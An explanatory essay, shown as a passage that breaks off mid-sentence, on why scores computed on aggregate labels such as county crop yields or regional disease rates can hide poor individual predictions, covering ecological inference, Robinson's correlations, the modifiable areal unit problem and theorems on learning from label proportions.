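# Why good scores on aggregate labels can hide poor individual predictions: surrogate metrics and location shortcuts in weakly supervised models

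## Group outcomes, individual predictions and the gap between them

Researchers often want predictions for individual people, fields or pixels when outcomes are recorded only as group totals or averages. Crop yield is a typical case. The United States Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes an average corn yield for a county, in bushels per acre, but not yields for individual fields. A satellite image divides the county into pixels about ten metres across. To train a model that maps yield at that scale, researchers can label every corn pixel with its county's average, as Singh, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) did in *AgroBench*, a public benchmark for the task. They then average the model's pixel predictions over each county and compare the result with the USDA's figure.

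That comparison doesn't test the map itself. If the map shows the east of a county yielding more than the west when the reverse is true, the errors can cancel and leave the county average correct. The model might also infer from coordinates or climate which county a pixel is in, and predict that county's usual yield for every pixel. Its county score could then be excellent, but a farmer couldn't use the map to compare two fields in the same county.

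### Why individual outcomes are missing

In elections the gap is deliberate. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires a secret ballot, so officials know how many votes each candidate received at a polling station but have no record of who cast them. The article appears in *International Standards of Elections*, from the OSCE, a European security organisation that also observes elections. *The Marginal Likelihood of two-way tables and Ecological Inference* (2025) gives a related example, in which the totals for two successive elections are public but no table shows how voters moved between parties. Pollsters can ask people how they voted, but Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) caution in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* that survey samples and self-reported votes may be unrepresentative.

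In other cases, someone has the individual outcomes but is not allowed to release them. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025) note in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* that statistical agencies generally publish demographic, economic and public health data only in aggregate, either for privacy or because of how they collect the data. For farm surveys, the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* (2024) allows the USDA to disclose farmers' answers only in a statistical or aggregate form that does not identify them. An official who breaks this rule risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

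Online advertising has a similar problem. When a person clicks an advertisement on one website and buys the product on another, linking the purchase to the click requires tracking that person across sites. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the browser blocks such tracking and reports only totals, so the publisher has a list of clicks and a count of the purchases that followed but cannot match purchases to clicks. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox have moved to aggregate reporting. Google cancelled its own programme of privacy tools in late 2025 (Beugin, Barford and McDaniel, 2026, *Lessons from the Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs*), and a developer notice for its Chrome browser, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, confirms that cross-site measurement through third-party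 cookies will remain possible there. Aggregate reporting may still spread. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has a working draft, *Attribution Level 1* (2026), for a browser interface that would give advertisers aggregate statistics, and Google commits to working on that standard in its *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*.

Individual labels are also expensive, because someone has to measure the yield at each spot in a field. In *MT-CYP-Net*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) say the scarcity of such measurements is what limits pixel-level yield maps; their own dataset has 1,859 yield points from eight farms in one Chinese province. Even county averages require a lot of data collection. The USDA's statistics service, NASS, sampled about 73,000 farms in its December 2025 survey. According to its *Row Crops County Estimates Methodology and Quality Measures*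 (2026), that survey alone does not provide enough data for county figures, so the agency adds a second survey of about 57,000 farms. Both are voluntary, and in 2025 about 40 percent of the farms in each responded.

A county yield is therefore an estimate too. NASS combines the survey answers with an index of land productivity in a statistical model, then adjusts the county results to agree with the state totals. For corn in 2025, the uncertainty in the median county yield was 4 percent of the estimate. Some of a prediction model's apparent error at county level may therefore come from error in the official figure.

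Researchers still use these figures because they are available and cover whole countries. *A systematic review of the use of Deep Learning in Satellite Imagery* (2022) found that 23 of 41 yield studies worked at county level, and attributed this to governments publishing the data at that scale.

### The vocabulary

An *individual* is whatever the model makes predictions for, such as a person, a field or a pixel. A *group* is a set of individuals for which only a combined outcome, the *aggregate label*, is available. Machine-learning researchers call individuals instances and groups bags. In the crop example, the group is all the corn pixels in one county in one year, and the aggregate label is the county's yield that year.

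Training on such labels is a form of *weak supervision*, which means training on labels that are coarser or less certain than the predictions wanted. The term also covers problems with no groups in them, such as images that careless annotators have mislabelled. Poyiadzi, Bacaicoa-Barber and colleagues (2022), in *The Weak Supervision Landscape*, write the aggregate case as

t = g(y₁, …, yₙ),

where the y's are the unseen outcomes of the n individuals, t is the label of their group, and g is the rule that combines them. For county yield g is an average, weighted by acreage. Two other choices of g have research literatures of their own.

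In *multiple instance learning*, outcomes are yes or no, and a group counts as positive if at least one member is positive. The idea comes from drug research, where a laboratory test shows whether a molecule is active but not which of its many possible shapes makes it active. In *learning from label proportions*, the label gives the share of each class in the group, for instance that 3 percent of a batch of clicks led to a purchase. Applebaum and colleagues stress that the aim here is still a small error on individuals, even though the training data contain only proportions. Usage is looser than these definitions. For example, *Learning county from pixels* (2023) treats predicting county corn yields as multiple instance learning, although a yield is a quantity, not a yes or no.

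Whatever the rule, many different sets of individual outcomes produce the same label. *Learning from Aggregate Observations* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) makes this point formally. Two equal-sized fields that average 180 bushels per acre may yield 180 each, or 160 and 200, or 200 and 160, and the average alone is not enough to determine which. A model has to learn the difference by comparing many groups with different mixes of members, which works only if the groups are comparable in the right way. Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades under the name *ecological inference*, the estimation of individual behaviour from group totals. The standard example is estimating votes by race. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of reading a pattern among groups as a pattern among individuals.

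Scores need some vocabulary too. *R²* is the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of predictions accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the overall average every time, and negative for anything worse. Researchers can calculate it over counties, over all the fields in a country or over the fields of one county, and this choice changes both the variation to be explained and the average used for comparison. Two R² values for the same model can therefore differ widely and both be correct.

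Two hypothetical counties each have three fields of equal size. The fields yield 150, 170 and 190 bushels per acre in one county and 190, 210 and 230 in the other. The county averages are 170 and 210, and the difference of 40 between them is *between-group variation*. The spread of 20 on either side of each average is *within-group variation*. An R² computed over county averages reflects only between-group variation, while one computed over all six fields mixes the two. Isolating within-group variation requires measuring each field against its own county's average.

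Groups on a map also show *spatial autocorrelation*, the tendency of nearby places to have similar outcomes. Neighbouring fields, for example, share rainfall and often soil. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that when researchers collect data group by group, the members of a group tend to be alike. Because nearby outcomes are similar, location alone can be a decent predictor. A model takes a *location shortcut* when it relies on where an individual is and ignores the features that distinguish it from its neighbours.

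### Three questions that one score can mix up

When people ask whether a model is accurate, they are asking whether it predicts group figures, whether it ranks individuals correctly within a group, and whether it works in places it has not seen. A model can do well on one of these and poorly on another.

Group accuracy is easier to check than individual accuracy because the aggregate labels are available by definition. One combines the individual predictions in the same way as the individual outcomes and compares the results with those labels.

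Testing how well a model ranks individuals within a group requires individual outcomes for at least some groups. One simple test is to draw two individuals from the same group with different outcomes and check whether the model predicts a higher value for the one with the higher outcome. Random guessing gets half of these pairs right on average. Both individuals come from the same county or precinct, so identifying the location does not improve a model's score.

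Checking whether a model works in new places requires a *geographic holdout*, which keeps whole regions out of training and tests the model on them. The usual random split is inadequate because it scatters the test fields among the training fields, and with spatial autocorrelation nearly every test field then closely resembles one in the training data. Holding out a year, as the AgroBench tests do, shows how a model handles an unseen season, but the same counties can appear in training through their other years.

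A model can pass any one of these checks and fail another. Greener fields might out-yield paler ones within every county, while one region grows a variety that is greener at the same yield. A model that relied on greenness would then rank the fields within each county correctly but get the regional levels wrong. Aggregate testing misses the opposite failure, where a model predicts county averages well but has no skill within a county. A model may also do well on both counties and fields in the Corn Belt, then fail where farmers irrigate. An R² computed over fields nationwide with a random split depends on all of these abilities, and nobody can tell from the number alone how much each contributed.

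Whether group or individual accuracy matters depends on the use. A national forecast needs only group accuracy. In October 2026 the USDA projected a US corn yield of 181.2 bushels per acre. Such a figure doesn't depend on which fields within a county did well, as long as the county averages and their weights are right. DTN Progressive Farmer's *After Rare USDA Correction, Corn Growers Question Crop Data Reliability* (2026) reported that the USDA revised its September corn estimates that month, after an error in acreage weights had distorted the yields for Kansas and Nebraska. Many official uses of county yields also need only group accuracy, including drought programmes and the setting of farm loan and insurance rates.

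NASS publishes a separate figure for a county only if enough farms report, and groups the remaining counties together. A model meant to supply the missing figures has to be right about counties for which it may never have had a label. The problem is more acute for a model trained in a country with good statistics and used in one without them.

Allocating aid to households requires ranking them within groups. If a government has already chosen its poorest district and must decide which families there receive money, a model that predicts only the district's poverty level can't help. Group-level predictions are also not enough for an advertiser bidding on single clicks within a campaign, or for a farmer deciding which field gets more fertiliser. The farmer also needs to know how much the fields differ, because the dose depends on it. Voting-rights cases fall between needing group outcomes and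 needing individual predictions. A court wants the average vote of Black residents and of white residents, not individual ballots, but those averages depend on how each group voted within each precinct, which precinct totals don't show.

### What a surrogate metric has to do

When a model is needed for individual predictions but the data contain only group outcomes, people score it on groups and hope the result also holds for individuals. The group score is then a *surrogate metric*, a computable substitute for the individual-level score they need.

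Developers use such scores mainly to choose: between two models, between settings of one model, or between stopping training now and going on. That suggests the test a surrogate must pass. It should rank models in the order in which the individual-level score would rank them. Write G for a model's error on groups and I for its error on individuals. For any two models A and B under comparison,

if G(A) < G(B), then I(A) < I(B).

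Group error can be a useful surrogate for choosing between models even if it differs greatly in size from individual error. If model A misses county yields by 6 bushels on average and model B by 9, choosing A is correct as long as A also has the smaller error on fields, even if both field errors are around 30 bushels.

The condition is hard to meet in practice, and whether it holds depends on which models are being compared. Almost any score will rank a working model above a badly broken one. But developers usually choose among the few best candidates, whose group scores are close together, and a small gain may come from better recognition of the group. For example, adding coordinates to a model's inputs could improve its county score while its ordering of fields gets no better, or even gets worse. A surrogate that worked well for comparing models without coordinates may stop working once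 a model with coordinates is included.

A surrogate can also pass the test when the winning model isn't good enough to use. It may rank ten models perfectly even though the best of them orders fields little better than chance. Group outcomes alone can't establish that the ranking is right. Checking it requires individual outcomes for at least a sample, and several models to score on that sample, since a single model gives no order to compare.

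## The arithmetic: how knowing only the group can earn a perfect score

A small example shows how group R² can rank two models in the wrong order. Five regions have 1,000 people each, and the share of people with a disease (the positive rate) is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, respectively. Health officials publish these rates but not who is ill.

Two models predict who is ill. Model A takes only a person's region as input and returns that region's rate, so everyone in the first region gets 0.3. Model B takes a person's symptoms and outputs yes or no. It is correct for 90 percent of the people who are ill and 90 percent of those who aren't.

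### The group score picks the wrong model

Model A's regional averages match all five published rates exactly, so its group R² is 1.00. In the first region, model B correctly flags 270 of the 300 ill people and wrongly flags 70 of the 700 healthy ones. That makes 340 yeses, a predicted rate of 0.34 where the truth is 0.30. Its other predicted rates are 0.42, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66. The squared errors add up to 0.004, and the squared deviations of the true rates from their average of 0.5 add up to 0.1, so

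R² = 1 − 0.004 / 0.1 = 0.96.

The order reverses when the models are scored on individuals. Model A gives everyone in a region the same number, so the best it can do is answer yes for everyone in regions with a rate above 0.5 and no for everyone in regions below it. It is then right for 70, 60, 50, 60 and 70 percent of people in the five regions, or 62 percent overall, while Model B is right for 90 percent.

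| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| R² on the five regional rates | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy on individuals | 62% | 90% |
| R² on individuals | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Ill person ranked above a healthy one from the same region (ties count half) | 50% | 90% |

A developer who chose by group R² would choose model A, which cannot tell any two neighbours apart.

The comparison treats A's output as a rate in the first row and as a yes or no in the second. A version of A that only answers yes or no would do no better. It could label 300 randomly chosen people in the first region as ill, 400 in the second, and so on. Its group R² would still be 1.00, and its expected accuracy would be 54 percent.

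Model B's worse group score is also easy to correct. The model has more false alarms than missed cases where the disease is rare and the opposite where it is common, so its predicted rates are all a little too close to 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 from each and dividing by 0.8 gives the true rates. This kind of distortion doesn't affect a correlation coefficient, which would be 1 for both models. But the correction only lets B match Model A, whose perfect group score no model can beat, however well it predicts individuals.

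*How Low Can You Go?* (2026), a study of union membership in the United States, predicts membership for individual survey respondents and then weights the predictions by each area's population to estimate local membership rates. It warns that the best model for individuals may not be the best for these weighted totals, so it checks candidate models against both individuals and state figures. The researchers preferred a hierarchical statistical model to XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method, partly because the hierarchical model was substantially better on state figures. That was reasonable because they wanted area totals. A doctor choosing between models A and B would need to prioritize accuracy on individuals instead.

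### How much location can explain

Model A does so well on groups because the regional rates vary only with region. Individual outcomes vary for many other reasons. The variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, splits exactly into a part between regions and a part within them:

total variance = between-region variance + within-region variance

0.25 = 0.02 + 0.23.

The total variance is 0.25 because half of all 5,000 people are ill, and a yes-or-no outcome with a positive share p has variance p(1 − p). The between-region part is the average squared distance of the five rates from 0.5, which is 0.1 / 5 = 0.02. The within-region part is the average of p(1 − p) over the regions. Location therefore explains 8 percent (0.02 / 0.25) of the variation among individuals and all of the variation among groups.

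Prediction errors split the same way. For groups of equal size, a model's mean squared error on individuals is its mean squared error on the group averages plus its mean squared error on how far each person departs from their group's average. For model A the sum is 0 + 0.23. For model B, with its answers coded as 0 and 1, it is 0.0008 + 0.0992. A group score measures only the first term, which for model B is less than 1 percent of the error. Improving that score further could barely reduce the error on individuals, and a developer could increase the second term by far more without noticing.

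Raw group errors, unlike R², can also look good simply because high and low outcomes cancel when averaged. *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* (2024) works through a case where individual outcomes are random numbers between 0 and 1 and a model predicts 0.5 for everyone. Its average squared error is 1/12 on individuals but only 1/(12k) on random groups of k individuals. The typical error therefore falls from about 0.29 for individuals to 0.03 for groups of 100, although the model has learned nothing. R² catches this, because the constant prediction explains none of the small variation between groups, but it doesn't catch model A.

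### Shuffling the predictions

A short proof shows that choosing a better group score cannot solve the problem. Take a group of n people with predictions ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ. The group's average prediction is

P = (ŷ₁ + … + ŷₙ) / n.

Any group-average score, whether R², mean absolute error or a correlation, is calculated only from these averages and the known group outcomes. Swapping the predictions of two members of the same group doesn't change their sum, so P and the score stay the same. Any reshuffling within groups is a series of such swaps, so every way of assigning a group's predictions to its members gets the same score, from the best ordering to its exact reverse.

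The same holds for multiple instance learning, because whether a group has at least one positive member doesn't depend on which member is positive. When the average is weighted, as county yields are by acreage, the proof covers only swaps between members of equal weight.

Randomly shuffling model B's predictions within each region would lower its expected accuracy across all five regions to 53 percent but leave its group R² at 0.96. In the first region, for example, assigning its 340 yes predictions at random would make about 56 percent of the predictions correct, down from 90 percent.

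A real model can't assign predictions arbitrarily. It calculates them from features, so two people with the same features get the same prediction in any region. With suitable assumptions about those features and how the groups formed, this restriction can be enough to link a good group score to accurate individual predictions. The group score alone doesn't measure how well the model orders people within a group, but researchers who have a few individual outcomes can use shuffling to test that ordering.

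### What matched totals leave open

To see how wrong a model can be about individuals when it has the total right, suppose a group has n members, m of whom are positive, and the model labels q members positive. Let t be the number of true positives, the positive members that the model labels positive.

There can't be more true positives than positives or than positive labels, so t is at most min(m, q). The remaining q − t positive labels must fall on people who are negative, and there are only n − m of those. So t is at least m + q − n, and it can't be below zero:

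max(0, m + q − n) ≤ t ≤ min(m, q).

The model is also right about the negatives it leaves unlabelled, who number n − m − q + t. Adding the two kinds of correct answer gives

accuracy = (n − m − q + 2t) / n.

In the first region, n is 1,000 and m is 300. If a model also labels 300 people positive, t can be anything from 0 to 300, so accuracy can range from 40 to 100 percent. In a region with 500 positives, a model that labels 500 people positive can have any accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. Across all five regions, a model with yes-or-no answers and a perfect group R² could have an accuracy as low as 24 percent.

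Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014), in *On Learning from Label Proportions*, prove the same floor in terms of how pure a group is. If all but a fraction η of a group's members share one label, a model can match the group's proportion exactly and still get a fraction 2η of the members wrong. They note that in the extreme case, where every group is half positive, a model can have no group error and be wrong about every individual. The idea behind such limits is older. Duncan and Davis published the "method of bounds" in 1953, and King, in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*, names it as one of two approaches that dominated ecological inference for nearly half a century.

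The range of possible accuracy narrows when positives are rare. If 50 of 1,000 people are ill and a model labels 50 people as ill, its accuracy can't fall below 90 percent. At 90 percent, the model has missed every ill person and labelled 50 healthy people as ill. Labelling everyone healthy would have scored 95 percent. The range is narrow because nearly all the correct answers are for healthy people, who are easy to get right. The share of ill people that the model finds can still be anything from none to all, so for a rare outcome, high accuracy and the right number of positive labels together don't show that a model can find the positives.

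### Why a test set may not expose the shortcut

If Model A got the regional rates by memorising them in training, testing it on new data can reveal this only if those data differ enough from the training data.

Suppose the test uses the same regions a year later, when the rates have become 0.33, 0.37, 0.53, 0.57 and 0.70. Model A still predicts last year's rates. It is off by three percentage points in four regions, and its group R² is 0.96, the same as model B's. Model A scores this well because regions with high rates last year mostly have high rates this year.

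Crop yields behave much like this. *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting methods on regional maize yields in 36 countries and wheat yields in 27, testing each on five later years. One baseline, Trend, uses no weather, soil or satellite data. Its prediction for a region is the average of that region's earlier yields, or an extension of the region's trend if there is a clear one. The paper correlated Trend's predictions with actual yields in two ways, across regions in one year and across years in one region.

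| Median correlation | Trend baseline | Best model compared |
|---|---|---|
| Maize, across regions | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Maize, across years | −0.27 | 0.33 |
| Wheat, across regions | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Wheat, across years | −0.46 | 0.34 |

For maize, a region's own history did almost as well as the best model at telling high-yielding regions from low-yielding ones, but it tended to rank a region's good years below its bad ones. This is probably partly because a very good harvest raises the region's running average just before yields fall back to normal. For wheat, the better models did improve on regional history at telling regions apart. The study has no field-level outcomes, so it can't show whether any model tells fields apart. But the same arithmetic applies if the region is the group and its separate years are the members. Differences between regions are large and persistent, and a pooled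 score mostly reflects those differences.

Holding out regions instead of years is a harder test, but a model can still score well by using the rates of neighbouring regions. Suppose the five regions lie in a row from west to east, in order of their rates, and each is held out in turn. A model with no information about individuals could predict the average of the adjacent regions' rates. It would be exactly right for the middle three regions and off by 0.1 for the two at the ends, which have only one neighbour each. Its R² on held-out regions would be 0.80, and its accuracy on individuals would be 62 percent, the same as model A's.

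A larger holdout removes more of this help. Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, predicted 6,404 maize yields in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania from satellite images, sometimes with rainfall data. Nine combinations of features and method had R² values between 0.17 and 0.30 when Adjei split the observations at random, but between −0.09 and −0.03 when Adjei held out a whole country at a time.

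The average yields in Adjei's data run from 1,256 kilograms per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, differences between countries make up about 27 percent of the total variance. A model given only the country would therefore score about 0.27 on the random split, close to the 0.30 that the best model scored with all its satellite data.

This doesn't prove that the models recognised countries. They may have reached a similar score in another way, and Adjei attributes the collapse to differences in yield levels between countries, whatever the cause. Most of the data are for fields, but the Nigerian observations are averages for administrative areas. The experiment also didn't hold out neighbouring regions within one country, so it doesn't show how much neighbours help there.

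### Robinson's correlations

Long before machine learning, social scientists found that correlations across groups can differ from correlations across individuals. The classic demonstration is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used 1930 US census data on 97 million people aged ten and over to calculate how illiteracy correlated with race and with foreign birth. Robinson calculated each correlation first for individuals, then using percentages for the 48 states, and then using percentages for the Census Bureau's nine divisions, each a group of states.

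| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight line can account for. A model that predicted illiteracy from race alone would have accounted for 89 percent of the variation among divisions but only 4 percent among people. About 84 percent of Black people in the census were literate, so the model would have been a poor guide to any one person.

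The figures for foreign birth are worse, because its correlation with illiteracy is positive for individuals but negative for states. About 10 percent of immigrants were illiterate, against 3 percent of people born in the country. But immigrants had mostly settled in states where the native-born were more literate, so states with many immigrants had less illiteracy. In 2011 te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state data, and they corrected the state correlation from −0.53 to −0.46, which is still negative.

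Suppose one model marks immigrants as likely to be illiterate and another marks the native-born. The second model has the relationship backwards, and its correlation with illiteracy among individuals is −0.118. Across divisions, however, its correlation is 0.619, so a developer who compared the models on group figures would prefer the second one.

Robinson's explanation is close to the one behind the accuracy bounds. The people in each area can be sorted into a table with four cells, such as immigrant or native-born by literate or illiterate. The group correlation depends only on the table's row and column totals, and many different sets of cell values fit the same totals. In the earlier derivation, m and q are row and column totals in a table of outcomes against predictions, and t is one of its cells.

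He also gave an exact formula. Write r for the correlation among all individuals, r_w for the average correlation within areas and r_e for the correlation among areas, which he called *ecological*. Then

r_e = k₁r − k₂r_w,

where

k₁ = 1 / (η_X η_Y) and k₂ = √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) / (η_X η_Y).

Here η_X² and η_Y² are the shares of variation in the two characteristics that lie between areas. For the disease in the five regions, this share is 8 percent. If Y is the disease and X is model B's prediction, k₁r is 12.5 and k₂r_w is 11.5, so the group correlation is 1. When characteristics cluster only weakly by area, as here, the group correlation is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change within the areas can change it greatly.

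When the individual correlation is positive, the formula gives a larger group correlation unless the correlation within areas exceeds the overall individual one by a certain factor. Robinson thought it practically never did, because all available evidence showed correlations within areas to be no larger than in the whole population. But in his own second example, foreign birth correlates positively with illiteracy among individuals and negatively among areas, which is possible under the formula only if the correlation within areas is larger than the overall one. So group correlations are often inflated, but one can't assume that they are or discount them by a standard amount.

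Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot validly replace individual ones. Others had made this point before him. In *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, Gelman (2011) quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who trace it to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike and credit Selvin with coining the term "ecological fallacy" in 1958.

### Redrawing the boundaries

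Both of Robinson's group correlations grew stronger when he grouped the same people by division instead of by state. He noted that in 1934 Gehlke and Biehl had already seen correlations rise with the size of the areas. Results for areas depend on how the areas are drawn, which geographers call the *modifiable areal unit problem*. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) divides it into a scale problem (the size of the units) and a zoning problem (where their borders run).

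Their first example is the link between population density and the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote. Within US states the link is generally positive, but its strength depends on whether the units are counties, school districts or legislative districts. They also ran simulations on a grid of 10,000 cells, merging cells into blocks of 4 to 100 and then shifting the blocks by one cell. In one set of runs, a variable had a significant negative effect for single cells but a significant positive effect under most groupings.

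They separate this problem from ecological inference, where researchers know which level they want but lack the data for it. For a model of individuals, the right level is clearly the individual, but where the boundaries are drawn still affects the score.

Properly weighted averages are fairly stable when group boundaries are redrawn, but unweighted ones can shift. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, gives the non-white share of Washington, D.C. as 69 percent for the whole city, 72 percent as an average over census tracts and 56 percent over zip codes. In simulations by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), regrouping areas had no substantial effect on means, but the size of the units had a clear and strong effect on variances. R² is therefore sensitive to unit size too, because it divides by the variation among groups.

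Suppose a third model, C, swaps the rates of neighbouring regions. It predicts 0.4 and 0.3 for the first two of the five regions, where the true rates are 0.3 and 0.4, gets the middle one right, and predicts 0.7 and 0.6 for the last two, where the true rates are 0.6 and 0.7. Its R² on the five regions is 0.60. If officials merge the first two regions into one and the last two into another, the true rates become 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65. Model C's averaged predictions match all three, so its R² rises to 1.00 even though its predictions for the original regions haven't changed.

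A different merger would hide the differences between regions altogether. Joining the region at 0.3 with the one at 0.7, and the one at 0.4 with the one at 0.6, leaves every group at 0.5. Location then explains none of the variation among individuals, and group R² is undefined because its denominator, the variation among groups, is zero.

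## When group totals are enough: theorems and their assumptions

Whether group totals are enough also depends on how the groups form. If officials assigned people to groups by lottery instead of by region, the totals would be enough to train a model of individuals and estimate its accuracy on them.

### A stand-in for each missing label

*Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with a method called EasyLLP. Suppose every group has k members, all drawn at random from one population in which a share p is positive. An analyst has everyone's features and each group's positive share a, but no individual labels.

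Take one member, whose label y is 1 or 0. The other k − 1 members are random draws, so on average a share p of them is positive. The expected number of positives in the group is

E[ka] = y + (k − 1)p.

Rearranging gives a stand-in for the missing label,

s = ka − (k − 1)p,

whose expected value is y. The analyst can estimate p by averaging the shares of all the groups.

The stand-in is nearly useless for any one person. If half the population is positive, everyone in a group of 100 with 53 positives gets s = 53 − 49.5 = 3.5, and everyone in a group with 47 gets s = −2.5. The stand-in becomes useful only over many groups. If people with a fever are more often ill, their groups contain slightly more ill people on average than other groups. The difference in group shares is only 1/k of the difference in individual illness rates, and multiplying by k recovers the full difference.

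To train a model, the analyst replaces the usual loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) with

s × (loss if the label is 1) + (1 − s) × (loss if the label is 0).

The formula's expected value equals the loss on the true labels, whatever the loss function. The same formula can score a finished model. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula's average over fresh groups is an unbiased estimate of the model's error rate on individuals, even without individual labels.

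This doesn't contradict the shuffling proof, because the theorem covers only models that calculate each person's prediction from that person's own features. Random grouping also removes Robinson's problem. It divides the variances of two characteristics and their covariance by the same number, k, so the correlation among groups is the same as among individuals.

The drawback of using s is its noise, since both s and the count ka have variance kp(1 − p). With groups of 100 and p = 0.5, the standard deviation of s is 5, ten times that of the true label. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that training needs roughly k times as many individuals to get a guarantee similar to the one for ordinary labels. A million people in groups of 100 therefore give about the same guarantee as 10,000 individually labelled people, or one per group. The noise is smaller for rare outcomes, and at p = 0.01 the standard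 deviation of s falls to about 1.

### What geography does to the stand-in

Suppose a group consists of people from one region, where the positive rate is p + d. The other members now have an average label of p + d, so the expected value of the stand-in becomes

E[s] = y + (k − 1)d.

For k = 100 and d = 0.1, the bias is 9.9 on a label that runs from 0 to 1. More data doesn't reduce it, and larger groups increase it. Training on these labels rewards recognising high-rate regions far more than telling neighbours apart. In the five-region example, the corrected score would give model A, which uses only a person's region, an accuracy of 12,050 percent.

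The error is harder to notice when regions are similar. With groups of 100, a region whose rate is only 0.1 percentage points above p still gets labels about 0.1 too high.

Using the region's own rate in place of p would fix this if each region contained many randomly formed groups. But published statistics usually give one total per region, so the region's rate is a itself. The stand-in then becomes ka − (k − 1)a = a, and everyone gets the regional average. Busa-Fekete and colleagues limit their results to random groups and leave other kinds to future work.

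### Matching the proportions

A more common method is to pick the model whose average predictions come closest to the known group shares. Yu and colleagues analyse it in two steps, from training groups to new groups and then from groups to individuals. For the first step, they prove that the error on new groups exceeds the error on training groups by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training groups m satisfies

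m ≥ (64/ε²) (2V ln(12k/ε) + ln(4/δ)).

V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate models is. Group size appears only inside a logarithm, so for ε = 0.1, going from groups of 10 to 1,000 raises the main term by about 65 percent. Members of a group may resemble one another, but the groups must be independent draws. Neighbouring counties do not meet this assumption.

The second step needs more assumptions. One version assumes that nearly everyone in a group has the same label, and extends the earlier accuracy floor to models that only approximately match the group's label shares. If a fraction η of the group's members have the less common label and the model matches that share to within ε, the model is right about at least 1 − 2η − ε of the members. As with a rare disease, giving everyone the majority label would beat this floor, so the guarantee alone doesn't show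 that the model has learned anything about individuals.

The other version assumes that each group is a random sample from one location and that the model's positive rate there equals the true rate. False alarms and missed cases are then equally common, so they cancel on average, but rarely exactly in any one sample. If the model is wrong about a fraction β of people, the typical gap between the predicted and true shares in a sample of k people is √(β/k). For samples of 50, that is 4.5 percentage points when β is 10 percent and 8.9 when it is 40 percent, so small gaps are evidence of few individual errors. For a county of 100,000 people, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 points, and a slight error in the official figure would hide the difference.

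Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*, give an exact formula for models that answer yes or no, when all groups are random draws from one population. Write I for the model's error rate on individuals and q for the share of people it labels positive. Then

expected squared group error = I/k + ((k − 1)/k)(q − p)².

Among models with q = p, the expected group error ranks them exactly as the individual error does, so it passes the test for a surrogate metric. Among models with different values of q, the second term can dominate. In the paper's counterexample, each person has one of two features. A third of the population has the first feature and is positive, a third has the first and is negative, and a third has the second and is positive. One model predicts positive only for people with the first feature and is wrong about two thirds of the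 population. Another predicts positive only for people with the second feature and is wrong about one third. The first model makes more individual errors but predicts the correct overall rate of positives, and for groups of 100 its expected squared group error is 0.007, compared with 0.113 for the second.

Since p and q are easy to estimate, an analyst can subtract the second term to estimate I. Li and colleagues prove that choosing a model by this corrected score, or by EasyLLP, approaches the performance of the best candidate model at close to the fastest possible rate as the number of groups n grows. If some candidate is right about everyone, the error falls roughly as 1/n. Otherwise, the gap to the best candidate falls roughly as 1/√n. Plain proportion matching also succeeds when a perfect candidate exists, and the number of groups it needs then grows only with the logarithm of k. However,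 a perfect candidate is rare in practice, because features rarely determine an illness or a vote completely.

For models that output probabilities, a perfect candidate isn't necessary. Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that if the candidates include the function that gives the true probability for every set of features, only that function minimises the expected proportion-matching loss. This holds for squared error and for cross-entropy, a standard loss for probabilities. They also simulated candidates too simple to include the true function, training a logistic regression on 100,000 points in random groups of 500. As training went on, the group loss kept falling while the loss on individual test cases rose.

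The formula also shows why region-sized groups are so uninformative. If the groups are random samples from different regions, the second term becomes the average squared error in the regional rates, and individual error still has a weight of only 1/k. In the five-region example, this score would correctly rank model B above model A with samples of up to about 160 people per region, but it would rank A higher with larger samples.

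### When differences between groups help

EasyLLP needs groups that differ only by chance. A method that Scott and Zhang proposed in 2020 instead uses groups with different positive rates. *Learning from Label Proportions by Learning with Label Noise* (Zhang, Wang and Scott, 2022) describes the method and extends it to more than two classes. The method pairs up groups and treats each pair as a noisy-label problem. Everyone in the group with the higher rate gets the label "positive", everyone in the other gets "negative", and the known rates determine how many of these labels are wrong. The method then corrects the loss for these errors.

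The underlying model is called *mutual contamination*, because each group is a mixture of the same two populations in different proportions. Suppose 30 percent of people in one region are ill and 70 percent in another, and 38 and 62 percent respectively have a fever. If fever is equally common among the ill in both regions, and also among the healthy, then

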